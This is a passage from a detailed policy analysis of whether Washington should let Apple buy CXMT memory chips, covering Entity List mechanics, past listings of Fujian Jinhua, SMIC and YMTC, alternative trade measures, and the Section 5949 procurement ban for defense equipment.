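Akhter argues mostly that Apple's business would improve CXMT's reputation. The Citi analyst he quotes called Apple's mere consideration of CXMT "a strong validation of CXMT's product reliability". The senators make the same argument, calling Apple the most demanding component buyer in the world and predicting that others would follow it. CXMT also had investors and foreign customers to win over. Two days before the essay came out, Semafor's *Chinese chip giant plays down US curbs* (2026) reported that the company was playing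 down American restrictions in its investor filings while trying to expand abroad.

But Akhter claims more than the facts allowed. He begins by saying that Apple is evaluating CXMT's memory, but later writes that "by meeting Apple's exacting standards" CXMT has proven that Beijing's subsidies worked. When he wrote, Apple was still testing the chips and had neither announced a result nor committed to buying them. Citi's note doesn't show that the chips met Apple's standards, because it describes how investors see CXMT. Apple's testing could impress investors even if the chips later failed.

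If being considered by Apple was enough to improve CXMT's standing, CXMT had that benefit by July, and Washington can't take it back by refusing Apple's request. A refusal might not even weaken it, because a supplier turned away for political reasons can tell other customers that nobody found fault with its chips. Washington can still prevent CXMT from gaining the stronger reference that would come from millions of iPhones running on its memory without trouble.

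The rush of orders from computer brands in July is some evidence that other buyers watch Apple, because news of Apple's tests set it off. But those brands were reacting to what the news suggested about Washington, so the orders are little evidence that they trusted the chips more. Even with Apple's approval, each brand would still have to qualify the memory in its own machines, since a chip that works in an iPhone may not work in a Dell laptop, though the approval would make brands more willing to start that work.

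CXMT's refusal to give Apple a discount also counts against a large reputation effect. If CXMT had expected Apple's name to bring in billions of dollars of new business, it could easily have afforded to cut its price to win Apple as a customer. But its fabs were full in 2026, so it had little use for new business. Having Apple as a reference customer would be worth more in 2028 or 2029, when the new fabs need customers, so the refusal is weak evidence about the period that worries Akhter most.

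Apple's offer to keep the chips in China would limit CXMT's revenue, but Akhter and the senators are right that it would do almost nothing to limit the reputation CXMT would gain from supplying Apple. The senators also say the limit would not last, because once Apple had qualified a chip it could extend its use worldwide with "a single procurement decision". Apple could technically do that, but the decision would be politically damaging. HP and Acer have so far kept CXMT's chips out of the laptops they sell in the United States, so a regional limit can hold at least for a while.

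Beijing gets a propaganda benefit whatever Apple decides. On June 28, a day after the news broke, the state newspaper Global Times published *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026). The article cited Chinese experts who called Apple's lobbying "solid proof" that Washington's blacklists had become shackles on American industry.

### Does Apple's history in China apply to memory?

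Akhter cites Apple's dependence on Chinese factories as a precedent. Drawing on Patrick McGee's book *Apple in China*, he writes that Apple was investing $55 billion a year in its Chinese supply chain by 2015 and that, by its own count, it has trained 28 million workers there. Apple is now struggling to move assembly to India and Vietnam. Much of its supply chain was still in China in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

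His list of what Beijing has been able to do to Apple includes two episodes besides the 2018 iCloud transfer and the 2024 removal of messaging apps. In 2022 Apple put a ten-minute limit on open AirDrop sharing in China, which protesters had used to pass information from phone to phone outside the state's control. In 2023 Chinese government agencies restricted the use of iPhones.

These episodes show that Beijing has power over Apple, but most don't show that the power comes from Apple's manufacturing in China. A company that runs a cloud service or an app store in China has to deal with Chinese regulators wherever it builds its phones. The restrictions on iPhones came from a large customer and would have hurt Apple just as much if the phones had been made in India. Apple gives way partly because it wants to keep selling in China. Launch sales of the iPhone 18 Pro rose 29 percent there in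 2026 but fell in the United States, according to Counterpoint figures reported by MacRumors.

Another episode in the essay fits the argument much better. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, recalled hundreds of Chinese engineers from its Indian plants amid reports that Chinese officials wanted to curb the transfer of equipment and technology to India. Beijing seems to have used its control of manufacturing skill to make it harder for Apple to leave China.

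Memory offers much less scope for that. Apple's $55 billion a year went into tools, training and a network of suppliers that developed alongside one another, none of which Apple could take with it when it moved. Buying standard memory requires no such investment, and Apple has already approved chips from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The quantity is also manageable. At the third quarter's average price, the industry sold DRAM at a rate of about 50 billion gigabytes a year, so the memory in Apple's Chinese devices would be a little over 1 percent of world supply.

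Apple can become dependent on a memory maker even for standard chips if no other company has enough to sell. As other makers turned to HBM, Samsung was reportedly the only company that could still supply phone memory in the quantity and with the consistency Apple needed. If CXMT cut Apple off during a shortage, Apple would have to outbid other customers for replacement chips and might have to delay some products. In a glut, Apple could replace CXMT in the time it took to place new orders.

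As long as Apple used the chips only in devices for the Chinese market, they would also give Beijing little new leverage. Chinese officials can already stop iPhone sales in China without cutting off memory, and they can disrupt assembly while most of it remains there. CXMT's memory would add real leverage if Apple put it in phones assembled in India and sold in Europe or the United States, because Beijing could again disrupt a supply chain that Apple had spent heavily to move out of China.

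Akhter reasonably replies that Apple could have used factories elsewhere, but came to depend on Chinese ones because their growing scale made the alternatives less competitive. The same could happen with memory if Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron gave up ordinary DRAM or fell far behind in it. But the dependence would then result from those three companies' decline, and Apple's orders for China would be a minor cause of that decline. The precedent therefore adds little to the argument about slumps.

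### ChinaTalk's case for buying now

ChinaTalk accepts several of Akhter's facts but disagrees with him about the purchases. It recommends that the United States welcome Chinese memory for products sold in China. It makes four arguments for this besides the bargaining power that American buyers might gain.

- CXMT gains little technically, since its existing customers are already demanding and export controls hold it back more than a lack of money does.
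- Profits from ordinary DRAM might tempt CXMT to use less of its capacity for HBM, perhaps 15 percent where ChinaTalk had expected 20.
- Memory sold to Americans is memory that Chinese companies can't have. Device makers that can't get memory order fewer processors from SMIC, which then has less money to develop better ones.
- The three large makers will not abandon ordinary DRAM, because making it in volume improves the yields they later need for HBM. Two smaller Taiwanese makers, Nanya and Winbond, can also compete for the less demanding uses.

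ChinaTalk first recommends limiting the purchases to products for the Chinese market, but near the end of the article it prefers a broader policy, which is to permit CXMT's memory now and "slam the door later". Tariffs, or rules on how a supplier divides its output among customers, could reduce the risks in the meantime. If CXMT built fabs for American customers and then lost those customers, it would still have the debt.

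CXMT's delay in producing HBM while earning record profits on ordinary memory somewhat supports the argument about HBM. But the delay happened without any orders from Apple, so Apple's business isn't needed to cause it. More cash could also help CXMT pay for years of poor HBM yields, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. The effect on SMIC would occur only if Americans took a significant amount of memory away from Chinese buyers, and ChinaTalk expects the Chinese government to step in if that happened.

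ChinaTalk calls "stickiness" the most defensible argument against its position. A company that has done the work of qualifying CXMT has little reason to drop it when Samsung and Micron have chips to spare again, particularly for cheap products where price matters more than performance. ChinaTalk gives this argument less weight because the three large makers will still have better memory in 2028, but better memory matters much less in a $400 laptop than in an expensive iPhone.

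Customers' tendency to stay with a supplier also makes a ban harder to impose later. By 2028, American companies might be selling products with CXMT's memory, and a price slump would make that memory cheap. They would have good reason to lobby against a ban. Apple was already lobbying in 2026, before it had bought any memory from CXMT.

ChinaTalk's plan also conflicts with Apple's request for a promise that Washington would not cut off the supply later, because the plan depends on Washington being free to do so. ChinaTalk's reasoning implies that Washington should let Apple buy the chips but refuse the assurance, which is half of Akhter's advice. Without the assurance, Apple would have good reason to keep CXMT's share of its memory small and the other three makers qualified for every device. That would do more to prevent dependence than a pledge about where the phones are sold.

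## Choosing between an Entity List designation and other government measures

The US government could refuse Apple's request for an assurance and do nothing more. Akhter also wants CXMT on the Entity List. A listing would restrict what companies can send to CXMT but not what they buy from it, so it would put more direct pressure on CXMT's factories than on its customers.

### How the Entity List works

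Most American export controls apply to particular products, so a machine that can make advanced chips needs a license no matter which Chinese fab ordered it. The Entity List applies to particular recipients, and Steinfeld (2025) calls it the main example of an end-user control. Sending a listed company even ordinary goods can require a license, though other companies in the same country import those goods freely.

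Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on the Entity List. They can add a company by majority vote but have to be unanimous to remove one. To add a company, they need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that it acts against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a much lower standard of proof than a prosecutor has to meet. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. The listing takes effect when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes it.

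Each Entity List entry states which items need a license. Usually the license requirement covers everything subject to American export rules: goods located in the United States, American-made goods anywhere, and foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled American content (25 percent in most cases). The separate foreign direct product rule can extend the requirement to foreign goods made with American technology. An ordinary listing does not invoke the strictest versions of that rule, so in 2025 Senator Schumer's office published a request to list CXMT and apply the rule as well.

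The entry also gives the policy for reviewing license applications, which largely determines how much the listing hurts the company. Officials refuse nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial," but they may approve most of them under case-by-case review, so a listed company can keep many of its American suppliers.

### Why CXMT is still not on the list

CXMT has nearly been added to the Entity List more than once. According to Akhter, the government removed it from a draft of the list in 2024. An interagency committee approved adding it in 2025, along with DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but Commerce never published the decision. Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) attributes the delay to the administration's wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

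In September 2025, Commerce extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and Beijing reacted strongly. The Wire China (2025) says the rule added more than 20,000 companies and helped cause a sudden deterioration in relations. After President Trump reached a deal with Xi Jinping, the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year (Fortnam, 2025, *Senate Democrats*). *Cortez Masto Calls for Trump Administration to Restore Export Controls* (2025), from the senator's office, summarizes a letter in which four senators objected to the suspension, warning that blacklisted companies could again obtain advanced American technology.

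Listing CXMT would not automatically cover two of its main fab companies, even if the half-ownership rule were in force, because CXMT and its subsidiaries own less than a third of each. To cover them, Commerce would have to name each fab company in the entry or list enough of its other owners to bring the listed owners' combined stake to half.

Between October 2025 and mid-November 2026, Commerce added no one to the Entity List, the longest gap in more than a decade. The delay had consequences beyond the chip industry. A source in the Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026) said that companies the government had flagged but not listed had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. Diplomacy may not be the only cause of the delay. A July letter to the bureau, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), raised staffing problems and a slowdown in the bureau's work, including updates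 to the list.

On November 12, Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Lutnick to bar CXMT from the American market and deny it American technology (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*). Less than two weeks later, Commerce listed Megaspeed and six affiliates over suspected diversion of AI chips to China (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Commerce could therefore publish listings again, but Megaspeed is a Singapore company, and listing it was much less of an affront to Beijing than listing CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would be.

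As of early December 2026, CXMT was still not on the Entity List. Since the committee has already approved the listing, whether it takes effect probably depends less on new evidence against CXMT than on US relations with China.

### What a buyer could still do after a listing

CXMT makes its chips in China. If an Apple assembler buys them there and puts them into phones for Chinese customers, the chips never leave China, and paying a listed company is not an export. Apple can also order standard memory without giving CXMT any controlled design information, because the JEDEC specification is public, American export rules don't cover published information, and Apple can test the chips in its own laboratory.

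Working closely with CXMT would be harder. Export rules already restrict sending controlled technology to advanced Chinese fabs, and a typical listing would extend the license requirement to almost any unpublished technical information from the United States. An engineer in California would need a license to email CXMT confidential details of how a new iPhone processor handles memory. Apple would also need a license to mail a faulty chip from California back to Hefei for analysis, because the rules apply to all items located in the United States, even those made in China.

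Export law can occasionally apply to buyers too. In May 2025, Commerce warned that using certain Huawei AI chips anywhere in the world could break American rules, because Huawei had probably produced them in violation of export controls. Commerce could try the same argument about CXMT's chips if it had evidence that someone had illegally supplied the tools used to make them. It would need to make that finding separately, because an Entity List designation alone wouldn't establish how CXMT made its chips.

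A listing could still deter buyers by making CXMT's deliveries less certain. If Apple could save 5 percent on the $9.1 billion of memory that goes into its Chinese devices each year, it would save about $0.46 billion. If losing the supply mid-year would cost Apple $5 billion in delayed sales (an invented figure), a cutoff risk above about 9 percent would outweigh that saving. Apple's request makes sense given this risk, because a promise not to list CXMT would remove one of the main reasons to expect a cutoff.

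The threat of a listing already has some of this effect. In May 2026, Ray Wang told The Wire China that geopolitical concerns would make American companies "hesitant" to take on CXMT as a supplier. But HP and Acer did so for products sold outside the United States, which suggests that a company will accept the risk if it can switch suppliers and keep the chips away from American customers.

### Fujian Jinhua, SMIC and YMTC

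Akhter supports his advice with the examples of three Chinese chipmakers already on the Entity List. Their outcomes range from a complete stop to continued growth, mostly for reasons that have little to do with the list.

Commerce added **Fujian Jinhua**, another state-backed DRAM venture, to the Entity List in October 2018, with a presumption that export license applications would be denied. Jinhua had barely begun production and was still preparing for volume output, using technology from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and machines from American suppliers. After the listing, the American toolmakers pulled out their engineers and UMC suspended its work on the project. Jinhua could not bring its new fab into operation alone, and it stopped production within five months of the listing.

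Days later, the Justice Department charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing Micron's trade secrets. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, but a federal judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. The acquittal did not undo the listing, which required a lower standard of proof and was based on a different concern. Commerce had said that Jinhua's new output, probably based on American technology, threatened the long-term survival of American companies that supplied essential parts for military systems.

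That reasoning is the closest official precedent for Akhter's case against CXMT, and it includes a connection to defense that his case lacks. In 2018, the government listed a memory maker because its output might harm Micron, without showing that the company worked for the Chinese army. Commerce could give the same reason for listing CXMT, though it would have to explain why the danger is serious when Micron is earning record profits.

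When Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, the company had working fabs and many customers, and it faced a much milder license review policy. Officials would presume denial only for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometers or below, and would review other applications case by case. Documents that Congress released in 2021 showed that Commerce had approved 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers in about six months. SMIC kept growing in older types of chip, and by 2023 it was making a 7-nanometer processor for a Huawei phone without EUV machines. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how a company would cope with a listing under which Commerce refused most licenses.

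Akhter uses YMTC to show that a listing can deter Apple. He writes that Apple suspended its plan to buy YMTC's flash memory after the United States added the company to the Entity List, but Apple froze the plan first. Nikkei Asia reported the freeze in October 2022, and Commerce did not list YMTC until December. By October, Commerce had put YMTC on a list of companies whose use of American goods it could not verify and had issued broad new controls on chipmaking tools. Members of Congress were also criticizing Apple's plan.

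The correction weakens Akhter's case for a listing but strengthens his advice to refuse the assurance. Apple dropped YMTC when a listing looked likely, so the threat of a listing may be enough to stop it from buying CXMT's memory. A formal promise not to list CXMT would remove that threat. YMTC lost Apple's business but kept expanding, with state support and more Chinese equipment.

The three cases can't show how much a listing does by itself, because in each one the government also used or threatened other measures. A company's survival also doesn't show that its listing failed, since SMIC or YMTC might otherwise have grown faster, bought better machines or won more foreign customers. CXMT also differs from all three companies. It has working fabs and its own engineers, which Jinhua lacked, and it could spend some of its cash from the boom on spare parts and Chinese tools before a listing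 took effect. CXMT is therefore unlikely to collapse suddenly as Jinhua did, but a presumption of denial could still slow it considerably more than SMIC's listing slowed SMIC.

### Would Beijing retaliate against Micron?

In May 2023, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, citing security risks that it never explained in detail. Many people saw the ban as retaliation for American export controls. The following month, Micron warned that it could lose about half its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong, a loss equal to a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue.

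Mike Gallagher, who then led the House Select Committee on China, responded to Beijing's exclusion of Micron by calling for CXMT to be added to the Entity List immediately, according to Malay Mail (2023). He also wanted Commerce to keep all American technology, however basic, from CXMT and YMTC. CXMT was the Chinese company most likely to gain from Micron's exclusion, so his proposal would have denied Beijing part of the benefit. The Biden administration did not list CXMT.

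Akhter argues that American restraint does not prevent retaliation, because Beijing follows its own strategic and industrial aims, "independent of Washington's regulatory posture." But he also says the Micron ban was widely perceived as retaliation for American controls, and if that perception is right, Washington's posture did influence Beijing. Beijing's response to the half-ownership rule in 2025 also suggests such influence. It announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and the two governments then each suspended measures.

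Some recent evidence supports Akhter. Hsiao (2026), in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*, reported that on June 22, 2026, China barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 10 American entities by putting them on its own export control list. By then, Commerce had published no new listings for eight months. However, the Pentagon had named 65 more "Chinese military companies" two weeks before China acted, so American restraint was far from complete. Beijing may have been responding to the Pentagon's move, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

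Restraint reduces the risk of retaliation without removing it. The harm would also depend on what Beijing targeted. Another ban on Micron would do limited damage during the shortage, because the company could sell most of the memory elsewhere, but in a slump it might not find other buyers. Controls on rare earths would be worse for defense, since missiles, aircraft and other weapons use rare-earth magnets. A listing meant to protect a future source of military memory could therefore put the supply of other military parts at risk, which Akhter doesn't discuss.

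### What the other measures would do

The House letter, dated July 14 and posted on July 16, recommends three kinds of measures. The first, according to the House Select Committee on China, is to tighten the restrictions on YMTC and speed up a formal review of CXMT for listing. The second is a purchasing ban for sensitive systems, and the third is coordination with allies. The table lists the last two alongside four other options.

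| Measure | Aim | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter tool controls | Slow CXMT's growth and technical progress | Lost sales for toolmakers and less memory worldwide | CXMT adds fabs on schedule with other tools |
| Purchase ban for AI systems and critical infrastructure | Prevent dependence in sensitive systems | Tracing chips through suppliers, and fewer sources in a shortage | Barred chips turn up in modules sold under other brands |
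| Tariffs | Remove CXMT's price advantage in the United States | Higher prices for American buyers | CXMT's chips arrive inside devices that pay no duty on them |
| Allied coordination | Stop other countries' companies from replacing American suppliers and buyers | Concessions to allies and slow negotiations | Allied sales to CXMT rise as American sales fall |
| Temporary access | Relieve buyers while keeping the right to exclude CXMT later | A better reputation for CXMT and customers used to its chips | Buyers lobby to extend the deadline |
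| No action | Protect talks with Beijing and leave companies free to choose | Uncertainty for buyers and no protection in a slump | CXMT's chips spread into American products, or Micron delays fabs because of CXMT |

**Tighter tool controls** are the most direct response to the fear that CXMT will flood the market in a slump, because they limit how many chips it can make for any buyer. Since 2022, American suppliers have needed licenses to send equipment to Chinese fabs that make DRAM above a set technical level, whether or not the owner is on the Entity List. In December 2024, Commerce restricted more DRAM and HBM equipment country-wide, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. A listing would also restrict what those rules still let CXMT buy, such as ordinary parts, software and supplies for its older production lines.

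McGuire (2025), in testimony for a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, argues that listing companies one at a time can't keep up with China's chip industry. He wants country-wide restrictions on all equipment capable of advanced production. His proposal would avoid the problem of CXMT's separately owned fabs, since every Chinese fab would need a license for this equipment, regardless of who owned the fab. But it would also affect many Chinese companies besides CXMT, including makers of cheap chips for cars and appliances, so Beijing would have more reason to retaliate.

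Export controls on chipmaking tools lose force over time. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, suggested that Chinese stockpiling might already have made part of the December 2024 package obsolete. CSIS (2024) reported that Chinese companies obtained controlled products through overseas shell companies and domestic trading networks, and found that the controls had also pushed China toward replacing American equipment altogether. If China succeeded, the United States would lose both the sales and its leverage.

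Restricting CXMT's growth would also raise costs for memory buyers, which Akhter leaves out. Even if CXMT sells only in China, its growth frees other makers' chips for buyers elsewhere. If controls stopped that growth completely, the world would have at least 2.8 percent less capacity in 2027 than Yole's forecast implies. Prices would be about 1.6 percent higher if buyers responded to price as strongly as Irwin and Klenow assumed, or 10 percent higher with the much weaker response (0.3 percent more sales for each 1 percent cut in price) that better fits the current shortage. The real effect would be somewhat smaller, since CXMT's wafers yield less memory.

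**A purchase ban** would close the gap that a listing leaves, but only for the products it covered. The ban proposed in the House letter would cover memory from any company on the Entity List or the Pentagon's list, but only in AI systems, data centers, federal information technology and critical infrastructure, not in consumer phones and laptops. There was no general ban in place, although the committee titled its announcement "Hold Firm on Chinese Memory Chips Ban." The proposed ban would not clearly stop Apple from using CXMT's chips in Chinese iPhones.

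The letter calls for "guidance" through an executive order or agency directive. Guidance alone doesn't bind private companies, but Commerce could do so under a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries. It used that order in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software and in 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. To restrict Chinese memory, Commerce would have to find an unacceptable security risk and define which systems were covered. A narrow ban would be easier to justify and would cost little while CXMT has few chips to spare. It would overlap with Section 5949 on federal purchases but would also cover private data centers.

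Cotton's proposal to bar CXMT from the American market is wider in one respect, because it would also cover consumer products. But it wouldn't stop American companies from using CXMT's chips in products for other countries. HP and Acer already keep the chips out of products for the American market, and Apple has offered to do the same. The ban would therefore change little in current trade, but it would make that restriction mandatory and ease the senators' worry about Apple's pledge. To stop Apple's plan, Washington would need to forbid American companies to buy from CXMT anywhere, which neither the House letter nor Cotton's proposal clearly does.

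**Tariffs** would raise the price of Chinese memory. CXMT charged 5 to 10 percent less than its competitors in early 2026, so a duty of 5 to 11 percent would have canceled the advantage. If it sold at half its competitors' price in a slump, the duty would have to be 100 percent. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50 percent at the start of 2025, but that tariff applies to chips imported on their own, not to chips inside a laptop assembled in Vietnam. A tariff on the Chinese content of finished devices would cover those too, but customs officers would need to know who made each chip. Neither tariff would affect phones sold in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Taking on the World’s Factory* includes higher costs for Chinese imports in its plan for older types of chip, but accepts that completely excluding Chinese hardware will probably be impossible.

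Whether tool controls worked would depend on **allied coordination**, because ASML is Dutch and several important toolmakers are Japanese. CSIS notes that the 2024 rules exempted countries that adopted similar controls, as an incentive to do so. But McGuire found that advanced Chinese fabs were still getting allied tools, parts and servicing, and that American companies were losing market share as a result. If Washington listed CXMT without matching allied controls, some of the orders would go to Tokyo Electron or ASML.

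South Korea has more to gain than any other ally from limiting CXMT, because CXMT's two largest competitors are Korean. But SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and Beijing could pressure both fabs. Seoul might reasonably ask for secure American licenses for those fabs in return for its support. Coordinating purchases would be even harder, because Asus and Acer are Taiwanese, Lenovo is Chinese, and none of them needs Washington's approval to sell a laptop with CXMT memory in Europe or India.

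ChinaTalk prefers **temporary access**. The policy's weakness, which ChinaTalk acknowledges, is that companies want to keep a supplier once they have qualified it. A fixed end date in law would be more convincing than a promise to reconsider, because companies could plan for it and would have to win a vote in Congress to change it. Washington could also limit the share of a company's memory that comes from CXMT. Both conditions would make the purchases less valuable to Apple, but they would keep it from relying on CXMT in 2028, when prices may be falling and Chinese memory will be most tempting.

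**Taking no action** still leaves some restraint in place, because Commerce opposes Apple's plan, has given no public assurance, and could publish the approved listing at any time. It also requires little of the government and avoids a new dispute with Beijing. But the restraint depends on companies believing that a listing could still happen, and that becomes harder to believe each month Commerce leaves the decision unpublished.

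## Keeping barred memory chips out of defense equipment

For a defense contractor, the most important rule on Chinese memory is Section 5949, a federal purchasing ban that takes effect on December 23, 2027, regardless of what the U.S. government decides about the Entity List. A single barred chip deep inside a computer can violate the ban, and the contractor has to find out whether one is there.

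### What tampered or faulty memory could do

In a military computer, DRAM may hold targeting data, encryption keys and program instructions. Someone who altered a chip's design could make it return wrong data, fail when it receives a certain signal, or stop the constant refreshing that preserves its contents. The computer might then crash or, possibly worse, keep running with wrong data.

A memory chip is poorly suited to spying. It has no network connection and only responds to requests from the processor, so it would need help from software or another component to send secrets out. Each chip also holds only fragments, because a module spreads each piece of data over several chips. Many processors scramble or encrypt the data before storing it, though encryption doesn't prevent a chip from failing.

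Tampering at the fab would also be hard to target, because CXMT can't know which of its standard chips will end up in an American vehicle and which in an Alibaba server. It could put a dormant flaw in all of them, but its Chinese customers would then have the flaw too, and discovery would wreck its export business. A module assembler or broker who knows where an order is going could target a buyer much more easily, even if the chips came from Samsung or Micron.

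Chips from trusted makers also have serious faults. One is Rowhammer, known since 2014, in which heavy activity in one part of a DRAM chip changes data stored nearby. Manufacturers built defenses against it into DDR5. In September 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google reported in *Phoenix* that they had defeated those defenses on all 15 of the SK Hynix modules they tested, and had taken full control of an ordinary desktop computer in under two minutes. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but reduced performance by 8.4 percent. In *GPUHammer* (2025), University of Toronto researchers reported the same weakness in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. Changing one bit was enough to cut an AI model's accuracy from 80 percent to under 1 percent.

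Other research has targeted the memory module and its connection to the processor. *BadRAM*, presented in 2025, showed that false information stored on a module could undermine the protections of AMD server processors. AMD issued a fix. In *Battering RAM*, a paper for a 2026 security conference, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a $50 device placed between the processor and memory to get around encryption on Intel and AMD cloud processors.

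None of these attacks needed a hostile chipmaker, because the attackers ran a program on the machine or had physical access to it. So a military computer needs error correction, tight control over its software and a trustworthy assembly line no matter who made its memory. The best security argument for choosing chips by their maker is that testing can't rule out a planted flaw. A chip with billions of memory cells has far too many possible states to check, and a deliberate weakness could look like a design mistake.

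No public evidence shows that anyone has tampered with CXMT's chips. The FAR Council, which writes the government's common purchasing rules, makes a general case for the ban in *Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). It warns that adversaries have many opportunities to insert backdoors or malicious software while a chip is in production, but it doesn't accuse CXMT of doing so. The Council also wants to reduce the risk that an adversary could interrupt supply, which is closer to Akhter's worry about leverage.

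### What Section 5949 forbids

Congress passed Section 5949 in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. It covers chips that CXMT, YMTC or SMIC "designed, produced, or provided," and chips from their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. The Pentagon or the Commerce Department can add other companies it finds to be owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

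Section 5949 should cover chips from the two main fab companies in which CXMT holds only a minority stake, because it applies to affiliates as well as subsidiaries. The FAR Council proposes to define a subsidiary as a company more than 50 percent owned by its parent, which would exclude both fab companies. But federal purchasing rules generally treat companies as affiliates when one controls the other, and CXMT controls both.

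Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes two prohibitions, which lawyers call Part A and Part B. Under Part A, an agency may not buy an electronic product or service that includes a covered chip, such as a laptop with one CXMT chip among a hundred others.

Part B applies to critical systems, which include weapons, intelligence and cryptographic equipment, and military command and control, but not routine payroll, finance, logistics or personnel systems. An agency may not buy a product for a critical system if the product uses another product that includes a covered chip. The FAR Council's example is a ground station that controls a drone. The station could contain only American and Korean chips and still be barred because of the memory in the drone.

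When Congress passed the law, contractors weren't sure whether it also restricted the equipment they used themselves. According to the National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*, they were comparing it with Section 889, an earlier ban on Huawei and other Chinese telecommunications equipment that does cover contractors' own use. The proposed semiconductor rule is narrower and covers only what a contractor provides to the government, including services. A contractor could run its own payroll on computers with CXMT memory, but a company that hosted Army data on newly bought servers with that memory would probably be in breach.

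### The proposed rule

The FAR Council published its proposed rule on February 17, 2026, and took comments until April 20. Congress had set a deadline of December 23, 2025, for the final rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *Don't Let the Chips Fall Where They May*. Meeting it would have given contractors two years to prepare. No final rule appears to have come out by early December 2026, so contractors now have little more than a year. In June, the council proposed a separate rule to gather many existing supply-chain bans in one place. *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the bans and earlier rules that would move there. The semiconductor ban isn't among them, so it seems to be proceeding separately.

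Section 5949 binds the agencies from its start date even if the final rule is late. But contractors' detailed duties would come from the contract clauses the rule requires, and those clauses could still change.

The proposal would cover even purchases below the "micro-purchase" threshold, generally $15,000, under which officials can often just use a government card. It would also cover goods sold off the shelf to the public. The ban would apply equally to a sergeant buying one replacement laptop at a store and a program office buying a missile.

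Before making an offer, a company would have to conduct a "reasonable inquiry" into where the chips in its products came from. It could start with its own records, manufacturers' websites and supply-chain software. If those didn't give an answer, it would have to require its direct suppliers to make their own inquiries and certify the result, and they might have to require the same of their suppliers. By submitting the offer, the company would certify that it had made the inquiry and would not provide barred products. It would not need an outside audit, and it could rely in good faith on a supplier's certification unless it found a discrepancy or had another reason to doubt it.

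A company that found a CXMT chip could still make an offer if it disclosed the chip. The agency would then decide whether an exception applied, seek a waiver, or buy from someone else.

After winning the contract, the company would have 72 hours to report any barred chip it found or had reason to suspect in what it had delivered, although the law would have allowed up to 60 days. A contractor that gives timely notice about equipment somebody else made would face no civil liability for it. For the same protection, a contractor that made the equipment itself would also have to show a thorough, documented effort to find and remove the chips.

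PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, objected in April that the proposal was too broad in practice and would create new burdens across a wide range of contracts. The FAR Council estimates the total cost at $530 million in the first year and $1.86 billion over ten years, but one of the numbers used in that estimate looks too low. The council expects 2,295 companies to find barred chips in their offers in the first year, and describes them as 5 percent of all the prime contractors and subcontractors that would have to inquire. That number is 5 percent of the 45,900 prime contractors alone. Five percent of both groups together would be 13,770, although some of those companies would be reporting the same chip at different levels of one supply chain.

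The proposal would also require some chip designers to tell customers outside the government about barred chips. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, thought this duty could affect the wider market, but the effect on CXMT would be small. The duty would apply to designers that buy from SMIC or from a company added later, because the definition leaves out purchases from CXMT and YMTC. A commercial customer buying a laptop with CXMT memory would get no notice under this rule, and neither would a contractor who later bought that laptop secondhand.

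### Exceptions and waivers

Agencies don't have to remove covered chips from equipment they had before December 23, 2027, and they may use covered chips in spare parts and repairs for that equipment throughout its life. Weapons often stay in service for decades, so this exception could matter more to the Pentagon than to any other agency. A computer bought in November 2027 could lawfully receive a replacement module with CXMT memory in 2040. To prevent this, a program office would have to forbid it in the contract.

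The FAR Council proposes giving commercial products that have no alternative source another year, until December 23, 2028. It would also exempt most commercial services, such as hotel rooms, but not information technology or telecommunications. If the government added another chipmaker to the ban after awarding a contract, the contractor could generally keep using that company's chips to finish the contract.

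The head of an agency can waive the ban for renewable periods of up to two years. To do so, the agency head must find that no compliant product is available when needed at American market prices or at a price that isn't prohibitive, and that the waiver couldn't reasonably be expected to compromise critical national security interests. The secretary of defense can also waive the ban for any agency when critical national security interests call for it.

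A memory shortage would make the first finding much easier to make. If a contractor faced a nine-month wait for Samsung modules, the agency could argue that no compliant memory was available "when needed." The second finding would depend on the equipment, and should be far easier to make for a classroom laptop than for an encrypted radio. The number of waivers defense buyers need will therefore depend largely on how much trusted memory they can secure in advance.

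### Contracting limits from the Section 1260H list

The Pentagon lists CXMT as a "Chinese military company," which brings other limits, but these do much less to keep its chips out of equipment. They come mainly from Section 805 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, which bars certain Pentagon contracts and does not apply to civilian agencies.

| Date | What starts or ends | Effect on a CXMT chip inside another company's computer |
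|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2026 | The Pentagon may not make contracts with listed companies or companies they control | None, since the seller isn't CXMT |
| June 30, 2026 | The Pentagon may not make contracts with companies that hire listed companies' lobbyists | None |
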